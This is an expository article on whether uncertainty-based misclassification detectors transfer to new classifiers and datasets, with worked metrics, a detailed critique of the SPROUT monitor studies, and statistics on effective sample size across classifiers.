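# Do misclassification detectors transfer? The external validity of uncertainty-based error detection

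## Misclassification detectors and what it means for one to transfer

A misclassification detector checks a machine-learning classifier's predictions and flags those that are probably wrong. The classifier being checked, called the base classifier, might read road signs from a car's camera or sort hospital scans by urgency. The surrounding system withholds a flagged prediction and does something safer, such as slowing the car or having a radiologist look at the scan. Different research fields call this withholding rejection, omission or abstention. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites studies of it from 1970.

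Researchers test these detectors on a limited set of classifiers and datasets, but users attach them to other classifiers on other data. Whether the test results still hold depends a good deal on which part of the detector has to transfer.

### From class probabilities to a decision

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and predict the class with the highest probability. In a neural network, these probabilities usually come from the softmax function, which converts the network's raw class scores (its logits) into positive numbers that sum to 1. A misclassification is a prediction that differs from the true class. Researchers can check every prediction against the true labels during testing, but those labels aren't available when the classifier is in use, so a misclassification detector must rely on signs of uncertainty.

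Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of road signs into "stop", "yield" and "speed limit". For one blurred photograph it outputs the probabilities 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, so it predicts "stop". The detector then computes uncertainty scores, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class, here 0.55. A low MSP signals uncertainty, so the score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the MSP as the baseline for later methods.

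Entropy uses all three probabilities and measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The blurred photograph has an entropy of 0.97, using natural logarithms. The maximum for three classes is log 3, about 1.10, and dividing by it gives a normalized entropy of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a sharp photograph with probabilities 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, one minus the highest probability is only 0.04 and the normalized entropy is only 0.17.

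Another kind of score uses a checker, a second model that classifies the same photograph. The score is 1 if the checker disagrees with the base classifier and 0 if it agrees. Suppose the checker classifies the blurred photograph as "yield", so the score is 1.

Some rule has to turn 0.45, 0.89 and 1 into one decision. Plain averaging gives 0.78, so with an alarm threshold of 0.5, the detector rejects "stop". The sharp photograph averages 0.07 if the checker agrees, and passes. If the checker had also agreed on the blurred one, the average would have been 0.45 and the system would have accepted the prediction, so the decision depends heavily on how much weight the rule gives each score. An adjudicator is a trained version of the rule. It learns from earlier predictions, each marked right or wrong, which combinations of scores tend to accompany errors. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in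 *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, build their monitor, SPROUT, on this pattern.

Many detectors skip the combining step and put a threshold on a single score. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, write the rule in terms of confidence, which reverses the inequality. Their rule accepts the prediction for input x if k(x) > τ, where k is the confidence and τ the threshold.

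### Recall, precision and coverage

Suppose the road-sign classifier makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and the detector rejects 150.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 825 | 25 | 850 |
| Rejected | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Detector recall is the share of all misclassifications that the detector rejects, here 75 of 100, or 75%. Detector precision is the share of rejected predictions that are wrong, 75 of 150, or 50%. Coverage is the share of all predictions that the detector accepts, 850 of 1,000, or 85%.

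The detector lowers the error rate among accepted predictions, which Pugnana and colleagues call the selective error rate, from 10% to about 2.9% (25 of 850). It doesn't correct any errors, though, and the system now delivers 825 correct answers instead of 900. Khokhar and colleagues are explicit that a monitor can never raise the number of correct answers.

A lower error rate generally means lower coverage. For example, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted an answer as right if the true class was among the network's five most probable. They could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability at almost 60% coverage, with the network withholding its answer on the other 40% or so.

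Readers comparing papers should check which outcome each one counts as "positive". *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines sensitivity, another word for recall, over correct predictions. By that definition, the detector in the table above, which catches 75% of the errors, would have a sensitivity of 92% (825 of 900 correct predictions).

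### Ranking and thresholds

Recall, precision and coverage all change when the threshold moves. To compare uncertainty scores without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of wrong predictions that are flagged against the share of correct predictions that are flagged, at every possible threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, the area is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

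Suppose two wrong predictions have scores of 0.80 and 0.45, and three correct ones have scores of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. These form six pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction. The score of 0.80 is higher than all three correct predictions' scores, and 0.45 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 rejects the predictions with scores of 0.80 and 0.60, which catches one of the two errors.

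If every score is halved, as might happen with a classifier whose probabilities are more extreme, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 0.83. But the highest score is now 0.40, so the threshold of 0.5 rejects nothing and recall drops from 50% to zero. AUROC measures only ranking, so a good value is no reason to expect any particular threshold to work.

Real classifiers differ in this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.93 for MSP, even though the wrong predictions had an average MSP of 0.80. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the AUROC was 0.87 and the average MSP of wrong predictions was 0.66. A rule that rejects every prediction with an MSP under 0.70 would accept a typical error on CIFAR-10 but reject one on CIFAR-100.

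Routine tuning of the same network can also change the scores. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, describe it as improving calibration (the agreement between confidence and accuracy) without changing the ranking of MSP. The ranking is preserved exactly for two classes but only roughly for more. For example, a prediction with probabilities 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 has a higher MSP than one with 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, but at a temperature of 2 the two maxima become 0.42 and 0.47, which reverses their order. Most pairs keep their order, but nearly all the values change, so a threshold set before scaling falls at a different point in the ranking.

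AUROC also does not depend on how common errors are. The detector from the table rejects 75% of wrong predictions and about 8% of correct ones. If it were used on a classifier with a 1% error rate, it would reject 75 wrong predictions and 825 correct ones out of every 10,000. Its precision would fall from 50% to about 8%, even though it would separate wrong predictions from correct ones exactly as well as before.

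Jaeger and colleagues describe another problem with comparing AUROC between classifiers. Each classifier makes different errors, so a change in training that makes a classifier worse may raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. They recommend averaging the error rate among accepted predictions over all thresholds, which also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. This is a fairer way to compare whole systems, but it doesn't measure performance at the specific threshold an operator has set.

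### Three claims that "it transfers" can make

External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for models, data and settings outside the study. The term comes from the social sciences. In 1963, Campbell and Stanley defined it as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalizes to, as quoted in *External Validity* (2015). Even a randomized experiment cannot guarantee external validity, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out, mainly because effects can differ between the cases studied and the cases of interest.

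*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) brings external validity into machine learning and distinguishes it from statistical validity (is the estimate reliable given the sample?), internal validity (is the effect causal?) and construct validity (does the study measure what it set out to measure?). A detector study can meet all three of these other standards even if its results apply only to the classifiers it tested. A further complication is that people use "transfer" for at least three different claims about detectors.

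The most modest claim is that the method transfers. Someone with a new classifier can collect labelled examples of its right and wrong predictions, retrain the adjudicator, set a new threshold, and get a useful detector, here called a refitted detector. Much of the literature works this way. Geifman and El-Yaniv construct their rejection rule for one given trained network. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, refitting the methods each time, and found no clear winner. They set the threshold from held-out data. For a target coverage of 85%, it is the confidence value that 15% of the held-out predictions fall below.

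A stronger claim is that a frozen detector works, meaning one applied to the new classifier without further training. This would be practical because nobody has to collect labelled errors first. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that a single adjudicator could serve every classification task as long as the set of scores stays the same, because it takes only scores as input, not raw data. The earlier SPROUT paper, *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023), does not claim that its results hold for classifiers outside its experiments. A detector can also be partly frozen. SPROUT loads a ready-made adjudicator but fits its checkers to the new training data.

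A detector that can run on any classifier does not necessarily work on every classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues describe "separated" rejectors, which use only the input and so can be placed in front of any model. They often reject less well because they cannot use the model's output. "Dependent" rejectors use that output, and their quality depends heavily on the quality of the confidence measure derived from it.

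The most demanding claim is that the same threshold gives about the same error rate on a new classifier. If 2.9% of the predictions accepted at a cut-off of 0.5 were wrong on the old classifier, about 2.9% should be wrong on the new one. An operator who has promised a certain error rate needs this to be true, but a good ranking does not guarantee it, as the halved scores showed.

Showing that a method works when refitted does not show that a frozen detector works or that a threshold keeps its error rate, because refitting replaces the parts that might have failed to transfer. For example, an adjudicator might be trained on the errors of decision trees, with a neural network as the checker. The two kinds of model err on different inputs, so disagreement is a strong sign of error and the adjudicator gives it most of the weight. If the base classifier is then replaced with a neural network much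 like the checker, both models will make many of the same mistakes and agree on them. A refitted adjudicator would shift its weight to entropy and might do well, but the frozen one would miss the shared mistakes. A study that refits every time would report success without detecting this failure.

A steady error rate can mislead too. If the new classifier is wrong only 2% of the time, a detector that rejects at random will also leave about 2% errors among accepted predictions. It keeps the promised rate without distinguishing errors from correct predictions, so any such test should report recall alongside the error rate.

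### What can be new

"New" covers several situations as well, and a detector may cope with one and fail in another.

A detector may face new data but a familiar type of classifier. Usually this means that someone trains the same kind of classifier on a new dataset. It can also mean distribution shift, where a trained classifier receives data unlike its training data. Jaeger and colleagues use a classifier that separates apes from bears. It may err on ordinary images like those in its training set. It may also receive an image of an ape of an unfamiliar breed, for which a right answer still exists. If it receives a picture of a house number, any answer it gives is wrong, so an ideal detector would reject all such pictures.

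The classifier may be new but come from a known family. König and colleagues call models a family when they share central parts of their training recipe, which includes the architecture and the training data. A larger version of a familiar network would usually belong to the same family. How much the models must share is a matter of judgement, and where a paper draws the line can make its result look broader or narrower.

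Moving to a new family is a bigger step, for instance from decision trees to neural networks, or between networks with unrelated architectures and training data. König and colleagues argue that researchers who extrapolate from small stand-in models to large ones cannot establish whether a result holds across scales or recipes by experimenting on the stand-ins alone. They also need experiments at larger scale. By the same reasoning, we would learn little about neural networks by adding more decision trees to a detector study.

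Finally, the task may be of a new kind, mainly regression. A regression model predicts a number on a continuous scale, such as tomorrow's temperature, whereas a classifier picks from a list. Almost every regression prediction misses by some amount, so "wrong" has no meaning until someone sets a tolerance. Hendrickx and colleagues formally define a prediction as a candidate for rejection when its distance from the true value exceeds ε, which is usually 0 in classification and greater than 0 in regression. A forecast of 21.3 degrees on a day that reaches 20.0 is an error at a tolerance of 1 degree but acceptable at a tolerance of 2. An ordinary regression model also outputs no class probabilities, so MSP and entropy can't be computed, and Khokhar and colleagues accept that their approach would need different scores for regression.

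## The SPROUT experiments and their stated limits

The question of transfer applies directly to SPROUT because users can attach its ready-made adjudicators to their own classifiers. Zoppi and colleagues presented SPROUT at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023. Khokhar and colleagues, including all three original designers, published an extended version in *Scientific Reports* in 2026.

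A detector could use less computation by rejecting every prediction whose MSP falls below a fixed value. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues tried a cut-off of 0.8 in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2024). It rejected almost no predictions in some cases and 62% of one logistic regression model's predictions in another. SPROUT's designers were wary of relying on a classifier's own confidence alone, because many neural networks are highly confident even on inputs far from their training data.

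### Nine kinds of uncertainty score

SPROUT has nine kinds of uncertainty measure, numbered UM1 to UM9. They use the input, the base classifier's output probabilities, checkers' answers, and the training examples nearest to the input.

| What it reads | Score | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Confidence range (UM1) | Share of the input's features that lie outside their usual range |
| Input | Bayesian uncertainty (UM4) | Entropy of the probabilities from a separate naive Bayes classifier |
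| Input | Reconstruction loss (UM9) | Error of an autoencoder when it rebuilds the input |
| Output probabilities | Highest softmax complement (UM2) | 1 − MSP |
| Output probabilities | Entropy (UM3) | How evenly the probabilities are spread |
| Checkers | Combined uncertainty (UM5) | Agreement with one checker, scaled by how sure the checker is |
| Checkers | Multi-combined uncertainty (UM6) | Average of UM5 over a group of checkers |
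| Checkers | Feature bagging (UM7) | The same average over copies of one model, each trained on a different part of the data |
| Neighbours | Neighbour agreement (UM8) | Share of the nearest training examples that the base classifier puts in the same class |

Features are the numbers that describe an input, such as the bytes a network connection receives per second. If 4 of 10 features lie outside their usual range, UM1 is 0.4. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats the features as independent, an unrealistic assumption for the pixels of an image. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar inputs well, so a large error suggests that the input is unlike the training data.

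For UM8, SPROUT finds the 19 training examples closest to the input and runs the base classifier on them. If 12 of them get the same class as the input, the score is 12/19, or 0.63. A low score suggests that the classifier's answers are unstable near the input. For UM1, a high score indicates uncertainty instead. A trained adjudicator can learn whether high or low values indicate uncertainty for each score, whereas plain averaging would ignore the difference.

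For UM5, Khokhar and colleagues print a formula that conflicts with their own description of the score:

UM5 = (−1)ᵏ × H

Here H is the entropy of the checker's probabilities, and k is 0 if the checker agrees with the base classifier and 1 if it disagrees. Khokhar's (2026) doctoral thesis, which covers the same work, specifies that the entropy is normalized to run from 0 to 1 but keeps the formula. A value of 1 is described as high confidence that the prediction is correct, −1 as high confidence that it is wrong, and 0 as maximum uncertainty, but entropy is high when the checker is unsure.

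Suppose the checker agrees with the base classifier and its probabilities are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. The normalized entropy is 0.17, so the formula puts an almost certain checker close to "maximum uncertainty". A hesitant checker with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 would get 0.89. Using 1 − H as the size would fit the description and give 0.83 and 0.11, respectively.

A small sample of scores in the 2023 paper also fits the description better than the formula. Two correct predictions have UM5 values of 1.00 and 0.99, and a misclassification has −0.21. Under the formula, 1.00 would mean that the checker agreed while giving every class the same probability. The sample isn't fully reliable evidence, though, because its columns for UM7, UM8 and UM9 repeat three earlier columns.

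The conflict also affects UM6 and UM7, which are averages of UM5. Anyone who rebuilt SPROUT from the printed formula would get scores near 0 for both confident agreement and confident disagreement, the two cases an adjudicator most needs to tell apart.

Feature bagging is unclear in another way. Both papers' overviews of the scores list it as using the input but not the base classifier's output, so it would measure how much a set of decision trees disagree about an input, regardless of the base classifier's prediction. But the 2026 formula compares each tree's answer with the base classifier's. This matters for transfer because a score that ignores the base classifier would stay the same if someone replaced that classifier with a worse one.

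### The 2023 test: new datasets, familiar classifiers

Zoppi and colleagues tested eight types of base classifier. Three use decision trees: a single tree, a random forest (many trees that vote) and XGBoost (trees added one after another to correct earlier errors). Logistic regression, naive Bayes and linear discriminant analysis are simpler statistical models. The other two, TabNet and FastAI, are neural networks designed for tabular data.

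The 33 public datasets cover network intrusion (11), spoofing attacks on biometric sensors (10), hardware failure (7) and connected devices (3), plus two sets of small images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Zoppi and colleagues trained every classifier on every dataset and recorded SPROUT's scores for each new prediction, along with whether the prediction was wrong. They recorded eleven scores rather than nine because they used UM6 with three groups of checkers. The experiments produced 264 files, one for each pair of classifier and dataset.

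Zoppi and colleagues trained the adjudicator on the files from 29 datasets, which held more than 13 million predictions. They chose a random forest of 30 trees, which detected misclassifications better than XGBoost did. They kept the other four datasets, with 1.8 million predictions, for testing: SDN20 and UNSW (both network intrusion), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fingerprint (biometric spoofing).

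This does test whether a trained adjudicator works on new datasets, since it learned nothing from those four. But Zoppi and colleagues tested no new types of classifier, because the same eight types were used in both training and testing. Although a random forest trained on SDN20 is a new model, the adjudicator had already learned from the errors of 29 other random forests. For a claim about other types of classifier, the sample size is therefore eight, even though those eight made millions of predictions.

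The adjudicator was also trained on datasets similar to the held-out ones: nine other intrusion datasets, nine other biometric datasets and Fashion-MNIST. The biometric datasets, including the held-out Fingerprint, all come from one project, which simulated four spoofing attacks for each sensor.

The base classifiers and the checkers also overlap, since every type of base classifier except the two neural networks serves as a checker. XGBoost is the checker for UM5. The three groups for UM6 are the tree-based models, the simpler statistical models and four variants of naive Bayes. UM7 uses decision trees. When XGBoost is the base classifier, UM5 compares it with another XGBoost model, which is likely to make many of the same mistakes.

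### Two results from 2023

Some classifiers got up to 40% of their predictions wrong on the held-out datasets. With SPROUT attached, the errors it failed to reject always stayed below 10%. Zoppi and colleagues count these residual errors as a share of all predictions, including the rejected ones. Rejecting predictions at random would therefore also lower this figure, so it needs to be read together with the rejection rate.

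The best result they describe in detail is for logistic regression on SDN20. The classifier's error rate was 0.2263, the residual error was 0 and the rejection rate was 0.2264. Out of 100,000 predictions, about 22,630 were wrong, and SPROUT rejected all of them plus about 10 correct ones, so recall and precision were both close to 100%. Any detector that caught every error would also have had to withhold more than a fifth of the classifier's answers.

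The separation could be this clean if the checkers were almost always right on SDN20, because nearly every disagreement would then mean that the logistic regression model was wrong. In that case, an operator would do better to replace the classifier with one of its checkers. The result shows that SPROUT can catch all the errors of a fairly weak classifier, which is easier than catching the errors of the best available one.

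The decision tree on UNSW was a harder case. Its accuracy was 0.852, and with SPROUT the share of predictions that were both correct and accepted was 0.802. SPROUT halved the errors. For 1,000 predictions, this gives:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 802 | 74 | 876 |
| Rejected | 50 | 74 | 124 |
| Total | 852 | 148 | 1,000 |

The detector rejects 124 predictions, of which 74 are errors and 50 are correct, so its precision is about 60%. It misses the other 74 of the 148 errors, so its recall is 50%. The error rate among accepted predictions falls from 14.8% to 8.4%. This is much better than chance, since rejecting 124 predictions at random would catch only about 18 errors.

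Zoppi and colleagues describe similar trends for the random forest on UNSW and for FastAI on MNIST. These cases are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that SPROUT always identifies "a huge fraction" of misclassifications. The adjudicator had trained on these types of classifier, so its performance can vary a good deal even on familiar types.

Both SPROUT papers compare a classifier that uses SPROUT to the same classifier without it. They don't compare SPROUT with a plain MSP threshold that rejects the same number of predictions. The results therefore show that the whole system removes errors, but not how much the extra scores and the adjudicator contribute.

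### Three monitors in 2026

Zoppi and colleagues had left deep neural networks for images and unsupervised classifiers, which learn from unlabeled data, for future work. Khokhar and colleagues added both. They built three separate monitors, each with its own scores and adjudicator, instead of applying the 2023 adjudicator to these classifiers.

The monitor for supervised tabular classifiers uses the same eleven scores and 30-tree random forest. Khokhar and colleagues added gradient boosting, another tree-based method, to the original eight base classifiers.

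The monitor for unsupervised classifiers covers eight algorithms that label each input as normal or anomalous. It replaces the supervised checkers with unsupervised ones, drops UM4 and UM5, and uses a random forest of 50 trees as its adjudicator.

The image monitor covers six networks: AlexNet, ResNet50, DenseNet, VGG11, GoogLeNet and InceptionV3. It uses only five scores, with XGBoost as the adjudicator. UM6 checks each network against the other five networks. UM5 uses VGG11 as its checker, so it can add little when VGG11 is also the base classifier.

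Khokhar and colleagues also varied which datasets they held out. For images, they trained the adjudicator on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, holding out each of the four in turn. They made five splits for supervised tabular data, each with 26 datasets for training and 5 for testing, and five for unsupervised classifiers, each with 7 for training and 2 for testing. This improves on the 2023 work, because a result from one split may depend on a lucky choice of datasets.

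It is hard to tell how much the rotation achieved for supervised tabular data. The paper lists one of the five splits, and its chart shows results only for SDN20, UNSW and Fingerprint, averaged over all five adjudicators. If these three datasets were used for training in some splits, the average includes adjudicators trained on them. If they were never used for training, the rotation did little to test how results depend on the choice of test data. In the thesis, Khokhar describes the study as using a single fixed split for each tabular monitor.

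The split that the paper does list holds out BackBlaze 2020, a dataset of hard-drive failures, but seems to include nearly all of it in the training data. One of the training datasets, BackBlaze 17-20, has 132,155 records, and the four yearly BackBlaze datasets have 132,161 between them. The chart doesn't show results for BackBlaze 2020, so the overlap doesn't affect the published figures for the other datasets. But fewer of the datasets were independent than the total count implies, especially for the unsupervised monitor. In the one split listed for that monitor, five of the seven training datasets are BackBlaze sets.

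The paper is also inconsistent about how many datasets it uses. The introduction and conclusion give 35, but the method section describes 29 tabular and 4 image datasets, which makes 33. The data section and its table both give 31 tabular datasets. Adding the 4 image datasets makes 35, so that is probably the right total. The figures 29 and 4 match the 2023 division into training and held-out datasets and may be left over from it. The published text is an unedited manuscript, and the journal warns that it may contain errors.

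### Where the new monitors worked

On supervised tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues again report almost no residual errors on SDN20. The logistic regression figures match those from 2023 to four decimal places, even though they are now supposed to be averages over five newly trained adjudicators. The match could be a coincidence, but the figures may come from the earlier experiment, so they shouldn't count as an independent replication.

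Detection worked less well for TabNet on UNSW. The rejection rate was about the same as the classifier's error rate, as it was for logistic regression on SDN20, but the detector still missed many errors. When these two rates are equal, the detector rejects as many correct predictions as it misses errors. A detector whose rejection rate matches the error rate can therefore be excellent or poor.

The monitor's results on images varied by dataset. On Food-101, it reduced AlexNet's errors from 16.69% to 3.28% of all predictions, a recall of about 80%. On CIFAR-10, it caught almost all misclassifications while rejecting relatively few predictions. But it removed only a small part of the errors on Flower and on FER2013, a set of facial expression images.

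The networks and the kinds of score were the same in all four tests, so the weak results must be due to the data. The scores may work less well on Flower and FER2013, or the three remaining datasets may have been poor training data for them. With only four datasets, the experiment can't separate these explanations. Khokhar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SPROUT is "extremely effective" for supervised tabular and image classifiers, which overstates a result that held for two image datasets out of four.

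The unsupervised monitor missed a substantial share of every classifier's misclassifications on HAI Pressure, a dataset from a power plant's control system, although Khokhar and colleagues report that it at least halved the errors. They suggest two reasons for the misses. One, which is plausible, is that the unsupervised checkers also learn without labels, so their disagreement with the base classifier is a less accurate sign of error. The other is that unsupervised classifiers always make more errors than supervised ones, but this doesn't fit the charts. The scale for unsupervised classifiers only goes up to 0.07, while some supervised classifiers come close to 0.4.

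### Which scores the adjudicators rely on

Khokhar and colleagues report how much each score contributed to the trained adjudicators. The shares for each monitor add up to 1, apart from rounding. The table below sums the shares of different UM6 groups, and a dash means that the monitor doesn't use the score.

| Score | Supervised tabular | Unsupervised tabular | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence range (UM1) | 0.032 | 0.054 | – |
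| 1 − MSP (UM2) | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.181 |
| Entropy (UM3) | 0.036 | 0.083 | 0.146 |
| Bayesian uncertainty (UM4) | 0.010 | – | – |
| One checker (UM5) | 0.189 | – | 0.107 |
| Groups of checkers (UM6) | 0.394 | 0.450 | 0.479 |
| Feature bagging (UM7) | 0.289 | 0.186 | – |
| Neighbour agreement (UM8) | 0.004 | 0.034 | – |
| Reconstruction loss (UM9) | 0.017 | 0.122 | 0.086 |

The checkers UM5, UM6 and UM7 together account for most of the total in all three monitors, with 87% in the supervised tabular monitor, 64% in the unsupervised one and 59% in the image monitor. These are also the scores whose formula is unclear. Neighbour agreement contributes almost nothing on supervised tabular data, though it is one of the slowest scores to compute. The full supervised monitor makes classification about four times slower, and the other two make it about five times slower.

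The shares describe what an adjudicator relied on during training, but they don't measure how much worse it would do without a given score. Two scores that carry the same information may split the importance between them, as could easily happen with MSP and entropy. The image column comes from XGBoost and the others from random forests, and the two methods calculate importance differently.

Even so, the differences between columns give some reason to doubt the suggestion that one adjudicator could serve every classification task. The two scores based on output probabilities have a combined share of 6% for supervised tabular classifiers and 33% for image networks. If the useful weights differ this much between groups of classifiers, an adjudicator trained on one group may rely on the wrong scores for another. The comparison is only suggestive, because the monitors also differ in the scores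 and data they use.

The supervised column raises the same doubt as the figures for logistic regression. All eleven values, before the UM6 groups are added together, are identical to those published in 2023, and Khokhar gives the same values in the thesis. The 2023 adjudicator was trained on eight types of classifier and 29 datasets, including one image dataset. The five 2026 adjudicators were trained on nine types and 26 tabular datasets. Separate training runs would be unlikely to produce the same eleven numbers, so the column probably describes the 2023 adjudicator.

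### From "cannot claim" to "generalize well"

In 2023, Zoppi and colleagues declined to claim validity for other classifiers, such as image networks and unsupervised classifiers. They thought SPROUT would suit any classification problem but wrote that it "cannot be generalized easily to regression problems".

Khokhar and colleagues repeat in 2026 that they cannot claim validity for other classifiers, but add in the same sentence that they believe the findings are "strong enough to generalize well to other classifiers". They now write that their results have the potential to apply to regression, though they accept that it needs different scores. Khokhar uses the same wording in the thesis.

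The new statement about regression is mostly a more hopeful version of the earlier caution, and neither paper includes a regression experiment to support it. If the scores have to change, the adjudicator also has to be retrained, so only the general design would carry over.

The statement about other classifiers has more support. The 2026 study covers more than 20 classifiers, including both groups that the 2023 paper excluded, and the same general method removed errors in all three settings, though unevenly. There is now better reason to expect that a monitor built and trained for an unfamiliar type of classifier would catch some of its errors.

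This evidence, however, is about refitted detectors. Khokhar and colleagues extended SPROUT to image networks by choosing new scores and training a new adjudicator on those networks' errors. The supervised tabular adjudicator could not run on them because it requires eleven scores as input and the image monitor supplies five. In each of the three settings, the adjudicator had been trained on errors from every type of base classifier used in the tests. The gap that existed in 2023 therefore remains, although the training now covers more classifiers.

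Khokhar and colleagues also argue that a classifier's internals should not affect their conclusions, because SPROUT treats the classifier as a black box. But the internals help to determine which inputs a classifier gets wrong, how confident it is when it is wrong, and how often the checkers share its mistakes, all of which affect the scores. They similarly argue that the wide range of experiments should smooth out the effect of one badly tuned classifier. That may hold for an average over many classifiers, but an operator usually has only one.

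The files from 2023 would have allowed a direct test on an unseen classifier, because each contains one classifier's results on one dataset. Zoppi and colleagues could have set aside the 29 training files for TabNet, trained the adjudicator on the remaining 203, and tested it on TabNet's predictions for the four held-out datasets. Setting aside the FastAI files as well would have made the test harder, because the training data would then have contained no results from neural networks.

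## What results on a few classifiers and datasets can show about others

If the 2023 SPROUT experiment had held out TabNet and FastAI for testing, it would have had about 450,000 test predictions, a quarter of the 1.8 million on the held-out datasets, but all from just two types of classifier. If the detector had worked on one and failed on the other, we would have little idea what to expect from a third.

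### Why predictions are the wrong thing to count

Predictions from one classifier share its faults. If a network is overconfident on blurred photographs, a detector that relies on the network's confidence will miss the network's errors on those photographs, all for the same reason. After the first few hundred errors, more errors from the same network mostly add detail about that network.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages. They use a formula that goes back to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. For m outcomes from one classifier, the number of independent outcomes that would carry the same information is

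m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here an outcome is whether the detector caught a particular misclassification. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two outcomes from the same classifier are than two from different classifiers. If ρ is 0, each outcome counts as one independent observation, and if ρ is 1, all m outcomes from a classifier together count as one. The divisor is called the design effect.

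For example, eight classifiers might have a mean detector recall of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between classifiers. For yes-or-no outcomes, ρ is the variance between classifiers divided by the total variance, which gives 0.10² / (0.80 × 0.20) = 0.0625. With 10,000 misclassifications from each classifier, the formula gives 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.0625), or about 16. We can therefore estimate the detector's average recall from all 80,000 misclassifications about as precisely as from 128 independent ones. A million per classifier would still count as 16 each, because the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 16 here.

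In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked the formula on real test results from language models. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, contains many variants of each mathematics question, generated from a template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 questions from 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 questions came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

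With ρ at 0.74, the formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8, the square root of 1 + 9 × 0.74. On held-out questions, it grew by a factor of 3.5. Qiu traced the gap to the draws from 100 templates, which used a large share of the available templates and so varied less than independent draws would. Adjusted for this, the formula predicted 3.49, against a measured 3.52.

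The penalty was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. There, ρ was about 0.04 for a typical system, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. But even a small ρ matters in detector studies, because they collect many predictions from each classifier. At a ρ of 0.04, 10,000 outcomes from one classifier give only as much information as 25 independent outcomes.

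The same reasoning applies to datasets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) treats the number of datasets as the sample size, however many examples each contains. In one illustration, tuning a decision-tree method improved its results on 10 of 14 datasets, worsened them on two and made no difference on two. The improvement is significant under the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which Demšar recommends and which ranks the 14 differences by size. A comparison between SPROUT and a plain MSP threshold could use the same method, with one difference in recall per dataset at equal rejection rates.

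### An interval for the next classifier

For the eight classifiers above, the standard error of the mean recall is 0.10/√8, or 0.035. With eight values, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors each way, so the mean is 0.80 ± 0.08. Treating the 80,000 misclassifications as independent would give ±0.003.

The mean isn't what most operators need, though. An operator attaches the detector to one new classifier, whose recall will differ from the mean much as the recalls of the eight differed from each other. The 95% interval for that classifier is

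0.80 ± 2.36 × 0.10 × √(1 + 1/8) = 0.80 ± 0.25

The interval's lower end is 0.55, so a detector that catches 80% of errors on average could miss almost half of them on the next classifier. The upper end is 1.05, which is impossible for a recall. The formula assumes a normal distribution, which is only a rough approximation here.

Testing more classifiers would narrow the interval for the mean much more than the interval for a new classifier. With 100 classifiers and the same spread, the interval for the mean would be ±0.02, but the interval for a new classifier would still be about ±0.20. Narrowing the interval for a new classifier much further would require a detector whose recall varies less across classifiers.

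These figures use each classifier's average recall over the test datasets. Suppose recall also varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.15, independently of the classifier. For a new classifier on a new dataset, the standard deviation of recall is then √(0.10² + 0.15²), or about 0.18, so the interval would be even wider.

Statisticians treat the classifier as a fixed effect if the conclusion concerns only the classifiers in the study, and as a random effect if those classifiers represent a larger population. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized psycholinguists for treating the words in their experiments as fixed while drawing conclusions about language in general. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, argues that the problem persists across psychology. Researchers routinely treat participants as a random sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even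 when they clearly intend to generalize over them. According to Yarkoni, this can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

Treating models as fixed is right when the conclusions are only about those models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the six language models it compares as fixed and the test questions as a random effect. The same analysis could not support a claim that a detector works on neural networks in general, because it leaves out the variation between the tested networks and other networks.

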